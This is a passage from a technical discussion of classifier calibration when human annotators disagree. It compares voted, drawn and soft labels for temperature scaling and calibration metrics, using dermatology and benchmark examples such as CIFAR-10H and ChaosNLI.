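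The importance-weighting identity contains a sum over labels, which is exactly what a random label needs. Take the mole that seven in ten dermatologists call benign, and a classifier that gives "benign" a probability of 0.9. The log loss is 0.105 if the drawn label is "benign" and 2.303 if it is "melanoma", so the average is

$$0.7 \times 0.105 + 0.3 \times 2.303 = 0.76.$$

If moles like this one are three times as common at the clinic as at the hospital, the identity multiplies the average loss by three. A hospital with many such moles does not need to know $\pi$, because if one random dermatologist has labelled each mole, about 70% of the moles contribute the small loss and 30% the large one.

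The wording of the TransCal paper comes closer to assuming one correct label. Wang and colleagues integrate the loss over inputs only, as if each input had only one possible label, and say that the log loss is lowest only when the prediction "recovers ground truth y". With random labels, the expected log loss is lowest when the prediction matches the label probabilities. But they also state the covariate shift condition in its general form, and adding the missing sum over labels makes their integral valid for random labels too.

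Park and colleagues observe that an inequality in their proof becomes an equality when the weights are exact and the classifier always gives probability 1 to the recorded label. No classifier can do this if the input leaves the label uncertain. The bound then still holds, but it is looser.

PseudoCal is an exception, because its cluster assumption requires that labels hardly vary among similar inputs. Suppose there is a dense group of moles, all far from any decision boundary, and for each mole 70% of dermatologists say "benign" and 30% say "melanoma". If the classifier predicts "benign" for all of them, blending rarely changes that, and PseudoCal counts nearly all of these predictions as correct. But about 30% of them are wrong if each mole's label is drawn at random from the dermatologists' answers.

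### One-hot labels and deterministic labels

A one-hot label is a list of numbers with a 1 for one class and a 0 for every other. This format implies nothing about how the label arose. If we write heads as (1, 0) and tails as (0, 1), each toss of a fair coin gives a one-hot label, and over many tosses the labels average about (0.5, 0.5).

Fitting with the log loss works in the same way. The log loss is a proper scoring rule, so if annotators choose "benign" with probability 0.7, its expected value on drawn labels is lowest at 0.7. If a large panel votes instead, the label is practically always "benign". The loss for a probability $s$ is then just $-\log s$, which keeps falling as $s$ approaches 1:

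| Probability given to "benign" | Expected log loss on drawn labels | Log loss on voted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

The labels behind both columns are one-hot, but only the voted ones are deterministic. If a classifier outputs logits (2, 0) for each of these moles, temperature scaling on drawn labels would set $T = 2.36$, which gives "benign" a probability of 0.7. On voted labels, it would push $T$ towards zero.

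A real calibration set also contains clear cases and mistakes, which keep the temperature from reaching zero. Tao and colleagues show the effect with three clusters of points on a plane. Two clusters each have a single label. Every point in the middle cluster has label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and its voted label is always the more common class. Temperature scaling on voted labels gave $T = 0.62$, which raises confidence. The ECE against voted labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while the drawn-label ECE rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Platt scaling and a method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin gave almost the same drawn-label ECE, so switching to either would not have helped.

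The damage to calibration came from voting on the labels rather than from their one-hot format. In Tao and colleagues' later experiments, a temperature fitted to one random annotator's label per example worked about as well as one fitted to the full annotator distribution.

Dogah recommends collecting repeated annotations and fitting the calibration parameters to them, and points out that this changes neither the model nor its training. Unmodified temperature scaling can therefore use ambiguous labels, which seems to conflict with the claim that its theory rules them out.

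### Where the datasets have one label

Most calibration sets nevertheless contain voted labels, or labels combined in a similar way. A weighted method fitted to voted labels from the hospital estimates how well the classifier would match voted labels at the clinic. If the weights are accurate, the estimate is good, but it can be far from the rate at which an individual dermatologist would agree with the classifier.

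The same happens to methods that match confidence to an estimated accuracy, because they start from the accuracy on the source data. Suppose that annotators split 70 to 30 on every input and the classifier always predicts the majority's class. Its accuracy is 1 if the labels are set by majority vote, and 0.7 if each label is drawn at random from the annotators' answers. With majority-vote labels on the source, the method would raise the mean confidence towards 1.

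Predicted labels lose the ambiguity even if the classifier has learned it. PseudoCal keeps only the class with the highest probability, so an image with probabilities of 0.55 for "benign" and 0.45 for "melanoma" counts as "benign", just like an image with 0.99 and 0.01.

The standard domain adaptation benchmarks, such as Office-Home and DomainNet, also have one recorded label per image. A low ECE on them shows that confidence matches agreement with the recorded labels, but not whether the classifier is less confident where people disagree. How much this matters depends on where the labels came from. It matters less for the computer-generated images that make up half of the VisDA task, because whoever generated an image knows which object it shows.

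Some evidence suggests that many of the "mistakes" in such a count are close calls. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, give each mistake a cost that depends on the vote. For a yes-or-no label, the cost is

$$\left|\log \frac{n_{\text{yes}} + 1}{n_{\text{no}} + 1}\right|,$$

which is 0.34 for a vote of six to four and 2.40 for a vote of ten to nothing. They then divide the total cost of a classifier's mistakes by the highest total it could have had. On 1.8 million online comments that several people had rated as toxic or not, a simple classifier based on word frequencies had an error rate of 5.3% but a cost of only 1.8%. The average mistake therefore cost about a third as much as a mistake on the average comment. On photographs of turkeys that annotators had checked for injuries, the error rate was 6.7% and the cost 4.2%.

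Kang and Mussmann call either answer "defensible" when the vote is six to four. Accuracy against voted labels still counts one answer as fully right and the other as fully wrong, and ECE uses that accuracy.

### How many people voted

A voted label is only deterministic if the panel is very large. With $n$ annotators, where $n$ is odd, and two classes, a class that a share $r$ of all annotators would choose wins the vote with probability

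$$P_n(r) = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, r^k (1 - r)^{n-k}.$$

| Share who favour the class | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 |
| 70% | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

A class that 60% of annotators favour wins a vote of 101 annotators about 98% of the time. If only one annotator votes, the voted label is the same as a label drawn from the annotator distribution. So if a different, randomly chosen annotator labelled each image in a dataset, the labels are already drawn from that distribution, and ordinary temperature scaling on the dataset fits confidence to it.

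The number of votes also affects whether the covariate shift condition holds. Suppose the hospital records the majority vote of five readers per image and the clinic records one reader's answer. The images are the same kind, and the readers at both places would give the same answers. For an image that 60% of readers call benign, the recorded label is "benign" with probability 0.683 at the hospital and 0.600 at the clinic. So $p(y|x) \neq q(y|x)$, and a classifier that is calibrated at the hospital is overconfident by 0.083 on such images at the clinic. Importance weights cannot correct this, because they depend only on the inputs. Unlabelled images cannot be used to detect it either. If both places use the same number of votes, the condition holds for voted labels whenever it holds for individual readers, but it can still fail if the two places have different readers.

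Tao and colleagues varied the number of annotations on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with about 51 human labels per image. When temperature scaling used voted labels, its drawn-label ECE rose with the number of annotations. This fits the table, since each additional pair of voters moves the recorded label further from what a single annotator would say. The extra annotations made calibration worse because the calibration method received only the winner of each vote.

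Small panels are also a poor guide to how much people disagree. In ChaosNLI, annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset has 100 new votes for each sentence pair, and the pairs were chosen because no answer had received more than three of five earlier votes. In the part that Baan and colleagues analysed, the most popular answer received about 75% of the new votes on average. Part of the difference is chance, since an answer that 75% of people favour gets three or fewer of five votes 37% of the time.

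### Whether ECE can measure calibration when people disagree

Baan and colleagues used those 100 votes to show what goes wrong with the usual measurement. They built an "oracle" that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes, so no classifier could represent the annotators better. They then compared it with RoBERTa, a language model that they had trained on this task:

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
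|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against voted labels | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against voted labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

By the usual measure, the oracle is the worst calibrated of the three. It always predicts the annotators' most common answer, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin, but its average confidence is only about 0.75. Temperature scaling made RoBERTa look almost perfectly calibrated by this measure, but barely moved its probabilities closer to the annotators'. The test also favored temperature scaling, because Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, on the same examples they used for evaluation. Scaling removed many of the worst errors on individual examples, but it also left fewer examples with almost no error.

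They conclude that ECE and similar measures are "not applicable" to data with inherent disagreement. Tao and colleagues describe this as showing that ECE is "ill-defined" because no unique correct label exists. That is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. ECE against voted labels is well defined, and is 0.25 for the oracle, but it penalises a classifier for representing the annotators correctly.

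Baan and colleagues would replace ECE with measures computed for each input. The strictest, which they call DistCE, is the distance in the last row of the table:

$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl| s_k(x) - \hat\pi(k \mid x) \bigr|,$$

where $\hat\pi$ stands for the observed vote shares. It equals the amount of probability that would have to move from some classes to others for the prediction to match the votes. They also compare the entropy of the prediction with that of the votes, and the order in which the two rank the classes. Entropy alone can miss a bad error. A prediction of 0.3 and 0.7 has the same entropy as votes of 0.7 and 0.3.

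DistCE needs many votes per input. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, but it is not one in the usual sense, where the score must be lowest on average at the true probabilities when labels are random. With a single vote per mole, 70% of them for "benign", the expected DistCE of a prediction $s$ is

$$0.7\,(1 - s) + 0.3\,s = 0.7 - 0.4\,s,$$

which is lowest at $s = 1$. It then favours certainty, just as voted labels do. With 100 votes per example, as in ChaosNLI, the problem is negligible. The squared distance that the Brier score uses does not have it at all.

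Tao and colleagues respond by keeping ECE and changing the labels. To compute drawn-label ECE, they draw one label per input from the observed vote shares, calculate ECE as usual, and average the result over 100 rounds. They argue that this matches the experience of a user who sees one annotator's answer per prediction. It meets the objection about the oracle, because the oracle's drawn-label ECE would be zero apart from sampling error.

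Sampling error does not average out completely, because ECE takes the absolute value in each round before averaging. For a bin of 100 inputs that all have a confidence and an annotator share of 0.7, the expected gap is about 0.037, both in a single round and in the average of 100 rounds. Comparing the bin's average confidence with its average vote share avoids the extra error from drawing labels.

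A more serious limit would remain with unlimited data. Suppose that a classifier gives "benign" a probability of 0.7 for two equally common kinds of mole. All dermatologists call the plain moles benign, and only 40% say so of the speckled ones. On average, a random dermatologist says "benign" for

$$0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

of these moles, so the drawn-label ECE is zero. Yet the classifier is too low by 0.3 for every plain mole and too high by 0.3 for every speckled one. For the speckled moles, it even predicts the class that most dermatologists reject.

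A change in the mix of moles would break this calibration, just as a change in the mix of sharp and blurred photographs did. DistCE is therefore more informative than drawn-label ECE about what will happen after a covariate shift. So is the pointwise error that Tao and colleagues use in their theory, which is the gap between confidence and $\pi$ for a single input.

Tao and colleagues supplement ECE with the log loss and the Brier score, both computed against the vote shares. In the example, the average squared distance between the classifier's probabilities and the vote shares is 0.18, and a classifier that matched $\pi$ for each mole would score zero. With only one drawn label per mole, the average Brier score is 0.42, the same as it would be if dermatologists split 70 to 30 on every mole.

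Two labels per mole are enough to tell these cases apart. Two randomly chosen dermatologists would agree on 58% of moles if dermatologists split 70 to 30 on every mole, and on 76% if half the moles were plain and half speckled. A sample of a few hundred moles would show a difference this large, so the whole test set doesn't need extra labels.

### When a fact settles the label

All of these measures treat the annotators' answers as the target. For a skin lesion, the clinic may care more about whether it is malignant. A biopsy may settle that, in which case dermatologists who disagree about a photograph of the lesion cannot all be right.

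Suppose 30% of dermatologists say "melanoma" for each of 100 similar-looking moles, and biopsies find melanoma in ten of them. The right probability for "benign" is 0.9. A model fitted to the annotator distribution would give 0.7, and one fitted to majority-vote labels would give a probability close to 1. Dermatologists might have good reason to say "melanoma" too often, since missing a cancer is worse than removing a harmless mole, but their answers would still be a poor estimate of how common melanoma is among these moles.

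A label can be random given the input even when each case has one correct answer. A mole is either malignant or not, but two moles that look the same in a photograph can differ. In one of the datasets that Kang and Mussmann use, the label is whether a person's systolic blood pressure exceeds 130 mmHg, and the inputs are age, gender, ethnicity and body mass index. The label comes from a measurement rather than a vote, yet the classifier was wrong about 21.7% of people. Better modelling might remove some of those mistakes, but people with the same inputs can have different blood pressure.

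When a case has one correct answer but no biopsy to confirm it, someone has to infer it from the annotators' answers. Kang and Mussmann credit the basic method to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 treated disagreement as a nuisance and estimated the true labels together with each annotator's reliability. The model assumes that every case has a true class and that each annotator has a fixed probability of giving each answer for each true class. The procedure alternates between estimating the true classes from the answers, giving reliable annotators more influence, and re-estimating each annotator's reliability from those classes.

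The result can be very different from the vote share. Take ten dermatologists who are each right 75% of the time, whether a mole is benign or malignant, and assume that both are equally common. If seven say "benign" and three say "melanoma", the odds in favour of benign are

$$\left(\frac{0.75}{0.25}\right)^{7-3} = 3^4 = 81,$$

or a probability of 0.99. The same tally gives 0.7 if it describes a real division of opinion. The figure of 0.99 also requires the dermatologists to make their mistakes independently. If an unusual pigment misled seven of them in the same way, the seven answers would be worth little more than one.

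Tao and colleagues use this kind of model in their case for annotator distributions, although they argue that disagreement is not "annotation noise to be corrected". Skin lesions are one of their main examples, but they simulated the readers for both of their collections of lesion images. For ISIC 2019, they took each image's recorded class as the consensus and drew its nine answers from a table of error rates in the style of Dawid and Skene. When the consensus is melanoma, for instance, a simulated reader answers "melanoma" 73% of the time. Every image recorded as melanoma therefore has the same annotator distribution, however obvious or doubtful it looks.

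The simulated readers thus disagree about images that each have one correct class by construction. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that making the disagreement depend only on the class is a simplification. Their results on these images show how well a method recovers a known distribution of answers, but give little evidence about whether that distribution is the right target for diagnosing skin lesions. The experiments on CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI use real annotators, so they are better evidence about disagreement.

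### When disagreement is information

Researchers in the opposing tradition think a dataset should record disagreement between labelers. According to Tao and colleagues, Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement is a signal, and that a majority vote discards information about how difficult a case is. Kang and Mussmann write that Plank and colleagues showed in 2014 that people labeling parts of speech disagree systematically, for linguistic reasons. In 2022, Plank argued for keeping such variation at every stage of machine learning, from collecting data to evaluating models.

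Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) state the position most strongly in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is itself the correct target, not a noisy estimate of something else. They trained small classifiers on ChaosNLI, on a collection of messages rated for politeness, and on the more ambiguous images in CIFAR-10H. Training on vote shares instead of voted labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' answers on all three, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, by an average of 32%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and was about the same on the other two.

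These results show that the approach works if the annotator distribution is the target. They are weaker evidence that it should be the target, because a classifier trained on people's systematic mistakes would also predict those mistakes better. The classifiers' uncertainty followed the annotators' more closely, and on ChaosNLI the correlation between them rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Disagreement that a classifier can partly predict from the text is unlikely to come from carelessness alone, but it could still come from a shared misunderstanding.

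Evidence from outside the votes is more useful. Kang and Mussmann cite a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, which found that even after receiving more context, people still disagreed about whether one sentence follows from another. If missing information or haste had caused the disagreement, the added context should have reduced it.

The two datasets that appear most often in this debate differ in whether each item has a correct label independent of people's judgments. One ChaosNLI example describes an elderly woman who "crafts a design on a loom", and asks whether it follows that the woman is sewing. Of 100 annotators, 35 said yes, 34 said that the sentences contradict each other, and 31 said neither. The answer depends on how people use the word "sewing", so no measurement could settle it. CIFAR-10H consists of tiny, blurry photographs of actual animals and vehicles. Even if people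 disagree about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, the animal was one or the other. For these images, $\pi$ is the right target for predicting what people will say, but not for predicting what was photographed.

Even for ChaosNLI, the vote shares depend on how the question was worded. The instructions told annotators to choose the best category if they were unsure, and warned that a low estimated accuracy could disqualify them. An accuracy check makes sense only if at least some examples have a right answer. Asking for a single choice also hides doubt, because the vote is unanimous even if every annotator is only 60% sure of the same answer.

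Baan and colleagues call separating real ambiguity from carelessness an important challenge. If the rate of careless answers is known, the correction is simple. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of answers are random clicks between two classes. The observed share $\hat{r}$ and the share $r$ among attentive annotators are then related by

$$\hat{r} = (1 - \varepsilon)\, r + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{\hat{r} - \varepsilon/2}{1 - \varepsilon}.$$

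If 10% of clicks are random, correcting for them changes an observed share of 0.70 to 0.72 and one of 0.95 to 1. The correction is small for a divided vote, but it can remove all of the apparent ambiguity from a clear case. A project can estimate the random-click rate $\varepsilon$ by mixing in questions whose answers nobody disputes.

For the skin classifier, the choice of target depends on how the clinic uses the probabilities. A doctor deciding whether to ask a colleague for a second opinion wants to know how likely the colleague is to agree, so the calibration set needs drawn labels. For deciding whether to remove the mole, the doctor wants to know the chance of cancer, so the calibration set needs biopsy results.

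Doctors mostly biopsy moles that look suspicious, so a calibration set of biopsied moles has a different mix of inputs from the clinic's patients. Reweighting can correct for that if doctors sometimes biopsy ordinary-looking moles too, and if the decision to biopsy depends only on what the photograph shows. But a doctor who orders a biopsy because the mole has recently grown uses information that the photograph lacks. Among moles that look alike, the biopsied ones may then be malignant more often than the rest, so $p(y|x)$ can differ between the calibration set and the clinic even though every label is correct.

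## Fitting confidence to annotators' disagreement

When the annotator distribution is the right target, temperature scaling on voted labels can do harm, as it did in Tao and colleagues' example with three clusters of points. After scaling, the classifier had a drawn-label ECE of 9.64%, mostly from the middle cluster, where annotators split 70 to 30. It was almost as badly calibrated as a classifier that is certain of every point. If the clusters are equally large, such a classifier would be overconfident by 0.3 on a third of the points, for a drawn-label ECE of about 10%.

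### Why voted labels make the temperature too low

Tao and colleagues prove two propositions about this failure. The one about its direction applies to a group of inputs with the same voted label, when a fraction $q$ of annotators choose that label and the classifier already gives it a probability above $q$. Fitting to the voted labels then pushes the probability towards 1, while fitting to the annotator distribution lowers it to $q$, which requires a higher temperature.

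The derivatives of the two losses give the same ordering under weaker assumptions. Write $\beta = 1/T$, $z_k$ for the logits, $s_k$ for the probabilities at that temperature and $y^*$ for the voted label. For one input,

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\bigl(-\log s_{y^*}\bigr) = \sum_k s_k z_k - z_{y^*}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\beta}\Bigl(-\sum_k \pi_k \log s_k\Bigr) = \sum_k s_k z_k - \sum_k \pi_k z_k.$$

The derivative on the right is larger by $z_{y^*} - \sum_k \pi_k z_k$, which is the voted label's logit minus the average logit of the annotators' labels. For logits (2, 0) and a split of 70 to 30, the difference is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. Both losses are convex in $\beta$, so if the difference is positive on average over the calibration set, fitting to the annotator distribution gives a smaller $\beta$ and a higher temperature. This happens even if the classifier isn't overconfident, provided it gives the voted label,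 on average, a higher logit than the labels the minority chose, which any reasonably accurate classifier does.

The classifier's mistakes keep the temperature from falling too far. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the unambiguous examples, but an unambiguous example that the classifier gets right also lowers the temperature.

The other proposition is that the error on a single input grows with disagreement, measured by the entropy of the annotator distribution, $H = -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$. It assumes that the classifier's confidence does not depend on the entropy and that the majority's share falls as the entropy rises. For instance, a confidence of 0.95 on every input is too high by 0.15 where 80% of annotators agree and by 0.35 where 60% do.

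Neither assumption is safe. With three classes, the most common label can have a larger share of the votes even when entropy is higher. A split of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.95. A classifier may also be less confident about disputed inputs, in which case the error grows more slowly or not at all. Tao and colleagues claim that a dependence between confidence and entropy would only strengthen their result, but that is true only if confidence is higher on disputed inputs. The proof also doesn't account for inputs with nearly unanimous votes. At a confidence of 0.95, the error is 0.05 when all annotators agree and zero when 95% do, so it falls before it rises as disagreement grows.

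The measurements still fit the general pattern. After temperature scaling on voted labels, the average error on CIFAR-10H was about 2% for images with nearly unanimous votes and about 18% for the most disputed ones. On ChaosNLI, where most sentence pairs are disputed, the average error was between 19% and 25% at every level of disagreement.

### Three kinds of calibration labels

How to correct the temperature depends on which labels the project has kept. If it has all the votes, soft-label temperature scaling replaces the voted label in the log loss with the vote shares $\hat\pi$:

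$$T^* = \arg\min_T \sum_i \Bigl[-\sum_k \hat\pi(k \mid x_i)\,\log s_k(x_i; T)\Bigr].$$

A mole with seven votes for "benign" and three for "melanoma" then contributes 0.7 times the loss for "benign" plus 0.3 times the loss for "melanoma".

The full votes also allow more flexible corrections. Dirichlet-Soft, which Tao and colleagues recommend, multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each class before the softmax:

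$$s = \text{softmax}(Wz + b).$$

With ten classes, the matrix method has 110 parameters to fit, and a penalty discourages large off-diagonal values. The matrix can represent annotators' habits, such as often labeling cats as dogs. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change the predicted class. Another method uses isotonic regression to map the classifier's confidence to the share of annotators who chose the predicted class.

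A project with one randomly chosen annotator's answer per example can use ordinary temperature scaling. If a project has several answers per example, it can first draw one at random for each example.

With voted labels alone, the amount of disagreement has to come from somewhere else. Label-smooth temperature scaling (LS-TS) takes it from the uncorrected classifier. It first computes the average probability that the classifier fails to give to the voted label:

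$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - s_{y_i^*}(x_i)\bigr).$$

It then takes this amount, $\bar\varepsilon$, away from every voted label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, so the target is $1 - \bar\varepsilon + \bar\varepsilon/K$ for the voted class and $\bar\varepsilon/K$ for each other class. With eight classes and an average probability of 0.8 on the voted label, the targets are 0.825 and 0.025. It chooses the temperature that minimises the log loss against these invented targets.

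### Results with real and simulated annotators

Tao and colleagues split the 10,000 images of CIFAR-10H into a calibration half and a test half. For a ResNet-50, a standard image network, fitting to the voted labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and a drawn-label ECE of 4.29%. Fitting to the full vote shares gave a temperature of 3.18 and an ECE of 1.51%. Fitting to one drawn label per image did about as well, with an average ECE of 1.53% over five random draws and temperatures that varied by only about 0.04.

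The table shows the drawn-label ECE, in per cent, from one run of each of the eight networks, so the entry for one drawn label on the first row is 1.45 instead of 1.53. DermaMNIST is a collection of skin lesion images reduced to 28 by 28 pixels.

| Data and network | No correction | Voted labels | Full votes | One drawn label | Dirichlet-Soft | LS-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
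| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99 | 4.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 2.37 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 | 2.57 | 4.16 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa | 35.97 | 11.63 | 3.45 | 3.20 | 3.19 | 2.65 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87 | 18.72 | 9.76 | 10.09 | 8.35 | 9.34 |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 21.28 | 17.04 | 7.10 | 7.47 | 6.32 | 15.49 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.56 | 22.25 | 5.13 | 5.07 | 3.94 | 5.05 |
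| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 37.55 | 24.65 | 3.29 | 3.28 | 3.18 | 7.36 |

Using one drawn label per example is never more than 0.4 percentage points worse than using the full votes. This is because temperature scaling fits a single number to thousands of calibration examples, so the randomness of individual answers averages out. When all the votes were kept, only about 250 CIFAR-10H images were needed to bring the ECE below 2%, whereas adding images with labels decided by vote did not help.

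A more flexible method does not make up for fitting to voted labels. When Tao and colleagues fitted the matrix method to voted labels, its drawn-label ECE was higher than that of plain temperature scaling for seven of the eight networks. They also tried a method that uses the classifier's outputs to choose a separate temperature for each input. When fitted to voted labels, it did worse than a single temperature on all eight networks.

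On ChaosNLI, though, most of the improvement comes from voted labels, which account for 17 of the 25 percentage points by which the full votes reduce RoBERTa's ECE. This helps explain an older, opposing view. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a model captures human disagreement as long as it is calibrated in the ordinary sense, so nobody needs to collect ambiguous labels. They report that temperature scaling or label smoothing came about as close to the human distributions as earlier methods that learned from them. Ordinary calibration can remove most of a large error and still leave an ECE of 10%.

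The four rows on skin lesions need more caution, because Tao and colleagues simulated the annotators in both collections. In the ISIC simulation, annotators choose the recorded class between 62% and 91% of the time, depending on the class. A confidence near 1 is therefore always too high, however clear the image. No single temperature can cap confidence this way without also flattening the less confident predictions. This probably explains why EfficientNet-B4 still had an ECE of 9.64% even with a temperature fitted to the test images' own vote shares. Isotonic regression can cap confidence, and its ECE was 1.77%.

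Isotonic regression had the lowest ECE for six of the eight networks, but a method with a low ECE can still give poor probabilities for classes other than the predicted one. On three of the four networks with real annotators, isotonic regression had a worse Brier score than temperature scaling on voted labels. Dirichlet-Soft had the best or nearly the best Brier score and log loss throughout, so it is the safer choice when the probabilities for all classes matter.

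### Guessing disagreement from confidence

LS-TS appears to get something for nothing. It never sees a dissenting vote, yet it reduced the drawn-label ECE for every network, and for three of them it did slightly better than the full votes. (This is possible because soft-label temperature scaling minimises the log loss, not the ECE. For DeBERTa, LS-TS had the lower ECE but the higher log loss.)

The difficulty is that a classifier can give the voted label a low probability for two reasons: annotators disagree, or the classifier is wrong. LS-TS treats both as disagreement. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier is almost certain of every prediction but matches the voted label only 80% of the time. Then $\bar\varepsilon$ is about 0.2, and the targets are 0.9 for the voted label and 0.1 for the other. The predicted class has an average target of

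$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74,$$

so LS-TS sets the confidence to 0.74. This is exactly right if annotators split 90 to 10 on every input. If they are unanimous, the right confidence is 0.80, and LS-TS has counted the classifier's mistakes twice. The voted labels and the classifier's outputs are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only these can tell which is true.

On ISIC 2019 with ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, LS-TS set the temperature much too high, at 3.98, compared with 2.68 using the full votes and 1.23 using voted labels. Its ECE was 15.49%, hardly better than the 17.04% with voted labels, and most of the remaining error is probably underconfidence. Tao and colleagues conclude that this network's confidence is a poor proxy for disagreement among annotators.

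Replacing $\bar\varepsilon$ with a fixed smoothing of 0.1 is no safer. The ECE of RoBERTa on ChaosNLI fell from 10.55% to 6.46%, but that of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H rose from 3.90% to 7.44% (the split in this comparison gave slightly different baselines). Anyone who uses LS-TS should check it against a few hundred individual answers from annotators, which would be enough to fit a temperature directly.

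LS-TS needs only the average level of disagreement. Finding out which inputs people disagree about is harder still. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, trained three language models on the voted labels of texts about emotions, film reviews and hate speech. They then compared the entropy of each prediction with the entropy of the annotators' votes. The correlations, averaged over the models, were:

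| Training and prediction | Emotions | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted labels, one model | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Voted labels with smoothing | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Voted labels, average of several models | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Vote shares, one model | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in disagreement. The texts had only three to six annotators each on average, so the measured disagreement is noisy and no method could have reached a correlation of 1. But models trained on vote shares did clearly better despite the same noise.

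Alies and colleagues also used the scores in a practical test, in which a method had to flag the ambiguous texts. Averaging several models gave an error rate of 41%, compared with 51% for random guesses and 37% for models trained on vote shares.

On the film reviews, smoothing reduced the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions and the annotators' votes from 2.66 to 0.25, far more than averaging several models did, although its correlation with disagreement was lower. Smoothing made the predictions less extreme overall, which greatly helps an overconfident model, but it did little to identify the disputed texts. A single temperature, even one fitted to the full votes, also does little to identify them.

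### Nine more comparisons and the size of the gap

Dogah measures the cost of voted labels by the Brier score instead of ECE. For each network, one temperature comes from voted labels and another from vote shares, and the gap is the difference between their Brier scores on held-out vote shares. The nine configurations consist of three sizes of network on CIFAR-10H and on each of two parts of ChaosNLI, with sentence pairs from the older collections SNLI and MNLI:

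| Size of network | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI, from SNLI | ChaosNLI, from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| Medium | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.119 |
| Large | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.074 |

All nine gaps are positive, and they remain positive when isotonic regression replaces temperature scaling. Positive gaps are nearly guaranteed, because the second temperature minimises the same score that the comparison uses, on the same kind of labels. The sizes of the gaps are more informative, but they do not isolate the effect of voting.

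Dogah fits the voted-label temperature on a separate validation set and the vote-share temperature on ChaosNLI itself. ChaosNLI contains only sentence pairs on which earlier annotators were divided, so if the validation set is an ordinary sample of SNLI or MNLI, the inputs change along with the labels. The ECE against voted labels suggests that this change matters. The voted-label temperature should have done better on this measure if voting were the only problem, but it did worse in five of the six language configurations. For the small network on the MNLI part, the ECE was 24.1% with the voted-label temperature and 4.1% with the vote-share temperature. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on ChaosNLI, and their Brier gaps were only 0.017 and 0.020.

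Dogah also claims that the gap grows with the size of the network, except on the MNLI part, where the order reverses. Dogah treats that result as inconclusive because accuracy was "near chance", but accuracy was between 50% and 53%, and guessing among three answers would give 33%. The large network on the SNLI part also had an accuracy of only 53%, yet Dogah counts its gap of 0.053 as support. That gap is 0.003 above the medium network's and has a standard deviation of 0.007 over three runs, so the evidence for an effect of size is weak.

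On CIFAR-10H the two papers agree closely. The Brier gap for ResNet-50 is about 0.002 in Tao and colleagues' results and 0.003 in Dogah's. This looks negligible beside the fall in drawn-label ECE from 4.29% to 1.51%, a reduction of almost two thirds. (Dogah reports ECE only against voted labels, where it barely changed, from 2.0% to 2.2%.)

The two measures differ because the Brier score squares each error. Suppose a classifier's confidence is too high by $g$ on every input, and the missing probability should be spread evenly over the other $K - 1$ classes. Correcting this lowers the Brier score by

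$$g^2 + (K-1)\left(\frac{g}{K-1}\right)^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\,g^2.$$

With ten classes, reducing $g$ from 0.0429 to 0.0151 lowers the Brier score by 0.0018, close to the published difference. For RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, the same calculation with three classes gives 0.015, and the published difference is 0.017. A small difference in Brier score can therefore correspond to an error in confidence that a user would notice. The log loss is more sensitive to the tiny probabilities that an overconfident classifier gives to the minority's answers, and for ResNet-50 it fell from 0.363 to 0.293.

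Tao and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.520 for RoBERTa on ChaosNLI after fitting to the full votes. That is too high if the score is, as both papers define it, the squared distance between the prediction and the vote shares $\pi_k$, summed over the classes. A prediction of one third for each answer scores $\sum_k \pi_k^2 - 1/3$, and $\sum_k \pi_k^2$ is never more than the most popular answer's share. If that share is 0.75 on average, uniform guessing would score at most 0.42.

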